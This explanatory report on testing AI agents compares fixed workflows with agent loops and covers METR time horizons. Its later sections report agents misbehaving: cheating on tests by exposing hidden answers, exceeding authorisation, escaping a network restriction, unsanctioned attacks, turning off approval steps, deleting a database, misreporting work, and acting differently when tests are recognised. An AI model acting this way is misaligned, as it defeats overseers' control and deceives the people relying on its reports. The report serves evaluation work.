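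This improvement is less impressive than it looks because the software now recorded the approved plan in its standard form instead of the model's own words, so differences in wording could no longer appear. Success rates had been between 97% and 100% throughout. The schema might help more where a model could choose a harmful plan, but both tasks had only one acceptable order.

Even with the added checks, the final harness used about 15% to 17% fewer tokens than the free agent with both models. Qwen finished 14% to 25% faster with the harness, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer. Dhage suspects that Gemma's plans needed more retries but did not count the retries.

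A refund agent's consistency score should exclude the wording of its plans, unless someone relies on the plan to approve the payment.

### Testing branch by branch

A complete set of branch tests can be small. In the refund workflow, the decision depends on the damage, the age of the order and the price, each with two possibilities, so there are eight cases to test. Repeating the tests adds no information unless a model call or outside data can vary.

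Software can produce such tests automatically. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) describes a system that converts written procedures into workflows and generates test cases to cover the conditions in them. In one example, a simulated run exposed an inconsistency in the converted workflow. Conversion typically took less than five minutes and cost under $3 per workflow on average.

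A fixed workflow makes most sense when the task already determines the stages. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, built a six-stage workflow that assigns customs codes to products. The tariff already divides goods into chapters, headings and subheadings, so a model doesn't have to work out that order. A customs officer can check the output of every stage, and a wrong code can be traced to the stage that caused it.

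A workflow that is easy to inspect can still be inaccurate. The workflow's first choice matched the benchmark's six-digit code for 64.2% of 632 products, though the researchers' audit suggests that some of the benchmark's codes are wrong.

*Compiled AI* (2026) sensibly recommends using ordinary code for the whole job if every step has a clearly defined form of answer. If some steps require understanding language but the overall order is known, it recommends having code set the order and call a model for those steps. The refund workflow belongs in the second group because it involves reading the customer's message.

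### Cases nobody listed

Fixed workflows are limited because their programmers have to foresee every kind of case. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a team building an agent that proposes improvements to recommender systems. The agent first followed a coded sequence, but new research papers and business conditions kept requiring new branches, so the team let the model decide what to read and what to repair. The harness still controlled permissions, budgets and output checks.

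The change created new problems because the agent could now keep reading without settling on a proposal, or reopen a broad investigation after a minor comment from a reviewer. The team had good reasons to give the model more freedom, but it restored some structure by requiring the agent to submit a complete proposal first and then fix only what prevented approval.

*Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) gives two further reasons to prefer an agent loop. If a customer corrects an earlier statement halfway through, an agent can revise its plan. Experts who can't program may find written instructions easier to change than code.

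The best measured evidence for agent loops comes from navigation. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each model follow the same 100 written routes through simulated buildings. In the agent loop, the model could request a camera image, move forward, turn left or right, or stop. Two fixed workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, set in advance when to query the model and how to use its answers, and also suggested places to move to, called waypoints.

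| Model | Loop | SmartWay | O2C-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 49% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 | 56.7% | 45% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7% | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 65% | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 62% | 62% |

Both workflows did slightly better than the loop with GPT-5.5, but 13 to 21 points worse than the loop with the two Claude models. A workflow that compensates for a weak model's mistakes can apparently limit what a strong one can do.

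The drop more likely came from how the workflows queried the models and handled their context than from the waypoints, though Zhou and colleagues say they could not isolate the effect. Even when the loop could move only between suggested waypoints, Opus 5.5 reached 83.7% and Fable 5.1 reached 81%. Making the waypoints optional raised Opus 5.5 to 85.7%, so some of the structure helped when the model was free to ignore it.

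These results don't necessarily contradict those of Kumar and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3.1 is an older model, and repeating the study with current models might favour the loop more. The tasks also differed. The students could study practice cases like the test cases and write a workflow to fit them, whereas a route through an unfamiliar building is harder to plan in advance. Neither study tested these explanations. An agent that reaches 83% in a simulator still fails one route in six, which is too often for a robot that works unsupervised.

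### Turning agent runs into fixed procedures

A company can switch from one design to the other over time. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft Azure Networking that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. An agent investigates new kinds of incident, and the system gradually converts the solutions that keep working into fixed procedures.

The conversion works like this:

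1. The agent investigates an unfamiliar incident. It can read data freely but needs a person's approval to change anything.
2. After a verified success, software extracts the tool calls, their inputs and the conditions that led to each one, and makes a reusable template.
3. The template becomes a hybrid procedure, with fixed steps and a few model calls, after at least ten successful runs. At least 90% of runs must follow the same sequence, with no safety violations, no recent human override and no failed tests.
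4. The hybrid becomes ordinary code after at least 50 successful runs in which the model's classifications are at least 99% consistent. The code must cover all the variation seen so far and pass its tests without the model, and a person reviews it.
5. If the procedure later fails, the system automatically moves it back to a form that uses a model.

Over eight months, fixed code went from handling no incidents to handling about 45% of them. By the end, hybrid procedures handled another 30% and agents the remaining 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. The change in mix makes that fall plausible. At the midpoints of Malik's ranges, an agent run uses 30,000 tokens and a hybrid run 3,000, so the new mix would average 8,400 tokens per incident, 72% fewer than an agent run. But Malik had no comparison group, and lower model prices may also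 have reduced the cost.

The thresholds are fairly lenient statistically. An agent with a true success rate of 74% would succeed ten times in a row about one time in twenty, and an agent with a 94% rate would succeed 50 times in a row about as often. That leniency may be acceptable for a network fault that engineers can reverse, but a shop should demand stronger evidence before it automates payments.

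The system also favours consistent behaviour, so it can turn a consistent mistake into code. If an agent always splits large refunds, a procedure made from its runs would split them too, and would pass tests generated from the same runs. Only a rule against splitting, or a reviewer who noticed it, would stop the procedure from going into service.

Using many runs at least helps separate necessary steps from accidental ones. *TraceCompiler* (2026), which describes a similar conversion method, points out that a single trajectory mixes the structure of the task with one agent's way of searching. If the refund agent opens an irrelevant order before the right one, a procedure copied from that run will repeat that step every time.

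Malik argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety, because fixed code is easier to reproduce and check. That holds only while the environment stays the same. One firmware update changed the format of a command's output and broke a fixed procedure, so the system moved the procedure back to a hybrid, which could read the new format. The failure was easy to notice because the procedure stopped working. If an update changed the meaning of a number but not its format, the code could keep running and take the wrong action.

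### What companies deploy

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had defined the sequence of tasks in advance, although a model often had some freedom within each task. Only one team let its agent explore without restriction, and it did so in an isolated environment with automatic checks.

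In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the results in 74% of the systems whose developers answered that question. Among the interviewed teams, 75% had no benchmark of their own and relied on methods such as user feedback and live comparisons between versions.

The survey records what developers chose, which is weaker evidence than a test of what works. Many participants came through the researchers' professional networks, and the answers date from April to November 2025, so they predate the strongest models in the navigation study. Companies may also use fixed workflows because they lack good tests for less constrained agents. Of the developers who had compared their system with conventional software or human work, 83% preferred the agent, but the survey defines "agent" broadly enough to include many fixed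 workflows.

Press reports about Salesforce's Agentforce support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, Salesforce was moving Agentforce towards rule-based automation because models behaved randomly and ignored instructions. Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that Salesforce called this account an oversimplification.

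### What the choice of path adds to testing

When the model chooses the path, the tester has to measure behavior that they could otherwise read from the code. Suppose the shop needs to know that the refund system always checks the policy before it pays. In a fixed workflow, the tester can confirm this by looking at the order of two lines of code. In a loop, they have to run the agent many times and count how often it skips the check. To show with 95% confidence that it does so less than 1% of the time, they need about 300 runs with no skipped checks. The result applies only to the mix of requests in the test.

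| What the shop needs to know | Fixed workflow | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy check always come before payment? | Read the code | Count omissions over many runs |
| Which actions can it take? | List the calls in the code | List its permissions, then test how it uses them |
| How much can one run cost? | Add up the longest path | Measure the spread and set a limit |
| Does it understand the message? | Test the model call repeatedly | Test whole runs repeatedly |
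| What happens with an unlisted case? | Check that it goes to a person | Test on kinds of request the developers never saw |

The last row is easy to neglect. The main reason to choose an agent is that it may handle cases nobody listed, but a test made only of listed cases can't measure this. The shop could withhold one kind of request during development, such as orders that arrived with a part missing, and use it only in the final test. It should give the same requests to a fixed workflow, because the agent's extra cost and risk are worthwhile only if it does better. Pan and colleagues found that only 39% of deployed systems had been compared with a non-agentic alternative.

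A fixed workflow makes the extra tests unnecessary only if code decides every action that has consequences, restricts the model's answers to a short list and sends anything else to a person. For example, if the model can only label a complaint "damaged", "late" or "other", the tester can run the code with each label and see the worst that a wrong label could do. The tester does not need to measure the consistency of the path, the choice of tools or the decision to stop. The tester still has to measure how often the label is wrong and whether rewording changes it, and to repeat the tests when the software around the workflow changes.

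If the model also sets the refund amount, or writes an email that goes out unchecked, the tester can no longer determine the worst possible outcome by reading the code. The tester has to measure those outputs as carefully as an agent's, even though the order of steps is fixed.

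## Longer tasks and stricter success bars

An agent that handles five-minute requests well may still fail at a job that would take a person an afternoon. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compares agents on jobs of different lengths using a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon can also be calculated for a stricter success bar, such as 80%, and it shortens very steeply as the bar rises.

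### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. The agent attempts each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. People review the attempts that look like cheating.
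3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the chance of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any success rate $p$ is then

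$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone, as one of the measure's main authors explained in a January 2026 note for METR. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The people in METR's tests came to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new employee's work than of an experienced one's. Because nearly all the tasks involve software, a shop can't use the result to predict how an agent will handle refunds.

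An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of the same length, even when it averages 50%. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, the model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If those shares are exact, its pass^k on these tasks is at least a third, however large $k$ is.

### From 50% to 80%

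In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart. On the original set of tasks, the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but 27 minutes at 80%. GPT-5, released four months earlier, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore about twice as long as GPT-5's at 50%, but only two minutes longer at 80%.

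METR moved to a larger set of about 230 tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models on it. The new horizons generally fell within the old margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is still about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Even at the 80% bar, an agent fails one time in five, which is far too often for it to pay refunds without review.

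### Extending the curve to 99%

Two points determine the whole curve, so anyone can extend it to a stricter bar. For Opus 4.5, $h$ is 289 minutes and the 80% horizon is 27 minutes. At $p=0.8$ the expression in brackets equals 1/4, which gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{\ln(289/27)}{\ln 4} \approx 1.71$$

At $p=0.99$ the expression equals 1/99, so the 99% horizon is

$$289 \times \left(\frac{1}{99}\right)^{1.71} \approx 0.11 \text{ minutes}$$

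or about 7 seconds. In the table, the first two rows contain METR's estimates, and the other three only extend the curves.

| Success bar | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min | 11 h 59 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 27 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| 90% (extended) | 9 min | 7 min | 18 min |
| 95% (extended) | 4 min | 2 min | 5 min |
| 99% (extended) | 29 s | 7 s | 19 s |

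The 7-second figure illustrates how steeply the fitted curve falls and is not a measurement of Opus 4.5. The table also gives a reason to doubt it, because GPT-5 appears to have a 99% horizon four times as long as that of Opus 4.5, the newer model. The 99% horizon is very sensitive to the 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon doubles and the 50% horizon stays the same, the 99% horizon becomes ten times as long. In March 2026, METR reported that other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

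The logistic curve also fits very short tasks badly, because it predicts almost certain success on them and models occasionally fail. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results.

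Some failures may not depend on task length. METR tried a curve that gives the model at least a 0.5% chance of failing even the easiest task. Under that assumption, a model has no 99.9% horizon.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at stricter bars to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%. Even if that is right, a company can't work out from a growth rate how reliable an agent is today.

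Even the 50% horizon is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that human completion times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it removes a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well.

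*How to game the METR plot* criticises the fit for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. With so few long tasks, the shape of the fitted curve affects the horizon estimate almost as much as the model's results do.

### Repeated runs at four task lengths

A time horizon is based on average success, so it doesn't show whether an agent can do the same long task every time. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how repeated success changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, 99 in each of four length groups. Ten open models attempted every task three times with a ReAct loop and three more times with a version that could also save notes, which produced 23,392 completed runs.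 The table gives some of the success rates with the plain ReAct loop.

| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

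Testing only short tasks would have been a poor way to choose among these models. Llama and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks but were 20 points apart on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks, with a lead well within the margin of error, but was 13 to 16 points behind the leaders on the longest.

The time a task takes a person explained only part of its difficulty for agents. With credit for partly finished work, average scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document tasks barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues explain that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, but a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. A company should therefore group its test tasks by kind of work as well as by length.

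Despite the paper's title, its main results are single-run success rates. Under the limits on pass^k described earlier, DeepSeek V3's pass^3 on the longest tasks could be anywhere from 51% to 80%. Every figure in the main table equals a whole number of tasks out of 99, which suggests that the table reports one result per task rather than an average of the three runs. A second table of the same results differs by up to about five points.

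The harness may also have caused some of the decline. It ended a run after 120,000 input tokens, or when the agent repeated the same call three times within six steps. The paper gives the maximum number of steps as 50 in one place and 70 in another. Longer tasks are more likely to reach such limits, so the harness may have stopped some agents on tasks they could have finished.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster on longer tasks than it would if the risk of failure at each step were constant. That conclusion depends on how many extra steps they assume longer tasks take, such as four times as many for the 30–120 minute group as for the shortest. When task length is measured in human time instead, success fell much more slowly than a constant risk would imply. DeepSeek V3's success rate was 92.9% on tasks of up to five minutes. With a constant risk per minute, it would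 have been at most 17% on tasks of over two hours, but it was 79.8%.

Two of the study's new measures are also hard to use. One is the variance in success rates across longer tasks divided by the variance across shorter ones. The strongest models had ratios of 2.4 to 2.6 and the others 1.3 or less, so Khanal and colleagues advise companies to look for a high ratio. But if an agent either always or never solves each task, and its average success rate is $m$, the variance is $m(1-m)$. Calculating the ratio with this formula gives 2.4 for MiniMax M2.5, whose reported ratio is 2.6, and 1.26 for Qwen3 32B, which matches the reported ratio. So the measure mostly repeats information already in the average success rates, and an agent that solved every longer task would score zero.

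The other measure counts "meltdowns", in which an agent's tool use becomes disorganised. At the study's threshold, a meltdown requires at least four different tools in five consecutive calls. DeepSeek V3 had a meltdown in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks. But the measure could wrongly flag an agent that lists a folder, reads a file, writes a program and runs it, and it would miss an agent that keeps repeating the same useless call.

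The study recommends splitting long tasks into short ones so that the agent succeeds as often as it does on short tasks. This works only if something checks each part. If a task has four parts and DeepSeek V3 succeeds at each 92.9% of the time, it completes all four about 74% of the time, less than its 79.8% on the longest tasks. With a perfect check after each part and one independent retry of any part that fails, it would complete all four about 98% of the time.

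Khanal and colleagues found that letting agents save notes didn't help either. It lowered partial-credit scores on longer tasks for six models and made little difference for the other four.

### Longer and less tidy work

Most of these tests use tasks that a program can mark, and agents seem to do worse on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026, they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The kind of work made a large difference here too. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

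Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that METR's chart exaggerates what agents can do on real work. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. This gap is a good reason not to use METR's horizons to forecast another company's work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the two sets of tasks and their definitions of success differ. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result.

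METR addressed part of this problem in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve quickly on work that a program can check but were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

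### When cheating counts as success

A success rate also depends on what the tester accepts as a success. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

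METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

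The figures are so far apart because few tasks determine the upper end of the curve. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, so rescoring a few runs can move the horizon by hundreds of hours. Excluding the runs with cheating also removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The same choice affects an ordinary success rate, though less. Suppose an agent succeeds without cheating in 60 of 100 runs, cheats in 20 and fails in 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 75% if the tester leaves out the runs with cheating.

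For delegation, cheating should count as failure, because the company wants the job done within its rules. This can underestimate a model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat. It can also overestimate how often the model succeeds honestly, because cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. A tester should therefore report the cheating rate alongside the success rate, and measure both again after changing the instructions.

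## Staying within the assigned task: a withheld release in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing complex tasks. But in internal tests it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done, and a success rate would not have revealed either problem.

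### What OpenAI disclosed

The public account of the decision rests mainly on what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it also fell short in how it described its work to the user. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when that was unsafe.

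The model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is plausible, because a missing file and a refused permission can both keep an agent from finishing a task, and training that rewards persistence may not teach it to tell them apart. But OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause, so the trade-off is only a possible explanation.

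Neither of these reports, nor Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, gives a violation rate, a number of runs or the threshold the model missed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope in one run in a hundred or one in five. The decision is still informative because OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its developer conference.

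Mint also describes a separate incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company said this agent did not use GPT-6.1 Astra.

### OpenAI's scope tests

OpenAI did publish its results for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. Its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of whether an agent respects restrictions.

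| What counted as a violation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying or bypassing a command that a safety check had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Working around an access error or similar warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing unintended harm in office software, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

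OpenAI made many of these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates don't show how often violations happen in ordinary use. Six days after the release, it added a warning that a test without failures does not mean a model is reliable in other settings.

The last two rows show how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the harness. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask for approval cut its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and the same rules cut GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. A shop should therefore test its refund agent with the rules the agent will have in service.

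OpenAI also simulated ordinary work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had each model continue from there with simulated tools. A monitoring model then rated the severity of any misconduct from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one flagged case, a user asked for a helper that would run every hour, watch for failing code checks and fix them. GPT-6 Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the approval step for individual actions.

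Thirty-four flags amount to about one per 1,600 tasks. A company that ran 1,000 similar tasks would have a 47% chance of at least one such violation. If it ran 10,000, it should expect about six.

### The UK institute's results

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less favourable result for GPT-6 Astra. Before the model's release, AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. It recorded whether the model attacked software outside the exercise.

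AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated everything the agent could reach, so the attacks did no real damage. AISI also switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a completed attack on an out-of-scope target. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 completed no attacks. Because one violation may be enough to cause serious harm, the right measure is the chance of at least one violation over several runs. If runs are independent, the pass@k formula gives this chance when violations replace successes. Over ten runs, it is $1-(1-0.292)^{10}$, or about 97%, for GPT-6 Astra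 and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The calculation assumes that every run draws a new scenario at random. If a tester instead repeats one randomly chosen scenario ten times, the chance for GPT-6 Astra lies between 29.2% and 97%, depending on how much the scenarios differ.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets. OpenAI's system card gives an earlier count from AISI's test, in which the model did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, so AISI may have changed the set-up or the way it counted.

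Two violations in 500 runs is a rate of 0.4%, which still gives a 98% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs. The true rate could be from about 0.05% to 1.4%. Explicit limits also work only for actions that someone has thought of, such as the shop's agent splitting refunds.

In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to violations, GPT-6 Astra always mentioned the scope of the exercise in its written reasoning, so inattention to the rules doesn't explain the attacks. The model also often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. It sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Counting how often an agent waits for a real answer is more useful than counting only its requests for permission, which would have made GPT-6 Astra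 look like the most careful of the three models.

AISI's test resembles OpenAI's test with the planted target, because in both an agent works on a very hard cybersecurity task with an unauthorised target within reach. Yet GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test and far worse on the other.

OpenAI wrote its test after an incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the test, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Perhaps the training removed the kinds of violation OpenAI had looked for and left others. A good score on one scope test is weak evidence of how an agent will do on another, even when the two look alike, so a tester needs several tests.

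### The Replit and Medicare incidents

In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The Princeton researchers believe tests like theirs could have predicted the incident. A compliance score would have been the most likely warning, provided the tester used the same instructions and let the agent delete things on a copy of the database. A severity score would then have distinguished the deletion from minor breaches.

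A coding benchmark would probably have missed the problem, because it checks whether the finished program works, usually in a disposable environment with nothing valuable to delete. Repeating the test may not reveal a rare violation either. If an agent deletes the database in one run in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that it won't do so in any of 100 test runs.

In September 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Help Net Security, the agent opened public and non-public files.

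Reading a file changes nothing, so neither τ-bench's method of comparing databases at the end of a run nor a score for destructive actions would have caught this violation. If the agent returned the requested figures, a success rate would have counted the run as a success.

The closest match among OpenAI's published tests is the one in which an access error blocks the agent. GPT-6 Astra still worked around the restriction in 19% of runs. A tester could also plant private files in a simulated portal and check the access log after each run.

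Rai describes the model involved as experimental. If that is right, a test just before public release would have come too late. Developers need to score how well a model stays within its assigned task before they connect it to the internet for training or internal use.

### Separate scores for success and scope

AISI has begun testing models for cheating, the problem METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The tester therefore has to check the record of the agent's actions as well as the result and the agent's summary.

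Counting a run with a violation as a failure makes the success rate more honest, but it doesn't replace a separate score. Suppose the shop compares two versions of its refund agent over 100 runs each:

| Result | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision, within scope | 70 | 80 |
| Right decision, outside scope | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong or no decision, within scope | 28 | 8 |
| Wrong or no decision, outside scope | 1 | 3 |
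| Success rate, ignoring violations | 71% | 89% |
| Success rate, counting violations as failures | 70% | 80% |
| Violation rate | 2% | 12% |

The new version scores higher on both success rates because it gives up less often, but it breaks the rules six times as often. The violation rate is the shop's only reason to keep the old version. GPT-6.1 Astra may have differed from its predecessor in a similar way, since it was less lazy but exceeded its scope more.

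The violation rate is no use by itself either. An agent that refuses every request will never pay an unauthorised refund.

### Severe cases disappear in an average

A violation rate counts a misleading sentence and a deleted database equally, and weighting each violation by its severity only partly solves this.

In OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks, 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks received a flag at severity 1 or 2, often for things like exaggerated claims of success. Only 0.063% received a flag at severity 3. If a tester counts each minor flag as 1 and each severe flag as 3, the average is 0.138 per task. Doubling the number of severe cases would raise the average only to 0.140, and a 1.4% fall in minor flags would cancel out that increase.

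Giving severe cases more weight makes the average more sensitive to them, but minor violations can still offset severe ones, as in the Princeton safety score. Setting a separate limit for each level of severity is better. For example, the shop might tolerate badly worded emails in 2% of cases but stop using the agent after one payment to a stranger.

Averaging over different kinds of violation causes a similar problem. With the approval rules in place, GPT-6 Astra's overall violation rate in the office tests was 3.0%. It took no destructive actions, but it made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the runs that tested for them. The 4.3% figure is more relevant to a shop that lets an agent pay refunds.

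### When the agent recognises a test

A test predicts how an agent will behave in use only if the agent behaves the same way when it is being tested. When a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result, AISI calls this evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, checked GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning for signs that the model recognized it was being tested. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo found such signs in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that the low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had only three days to test.

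A little arithmetic shows how much recognition can matter. Let $r$ be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test. If $v_R$ is its violation rate in those runs and $v_N$ its rate in the others, the tester measures

$$v = r\,v_R + (1-r)\,v_N$$

In real use, the agent will mostly have no test to recognise, so the tester wants to know $v_N$. If the agent never breaks a rule when it recognises a test, then

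$$v_N = \frac{v}{1-r}$$

In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If it had recognised half of the 10,000 runs as tests and falsified data only in the other half, its rate in that half would be 0.34%, which is still low. If it had recognised 95% of them, the rate in the remaining 5% would be 3.4%. If an agent recognises every run as a test, the results provide no direct evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

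The tester doesn't know $r$ either, because an agent can recognise a test without writing that it has. The news site Transformer points out that GPT-6 Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so the true rate may be higher than Apollo's figures.

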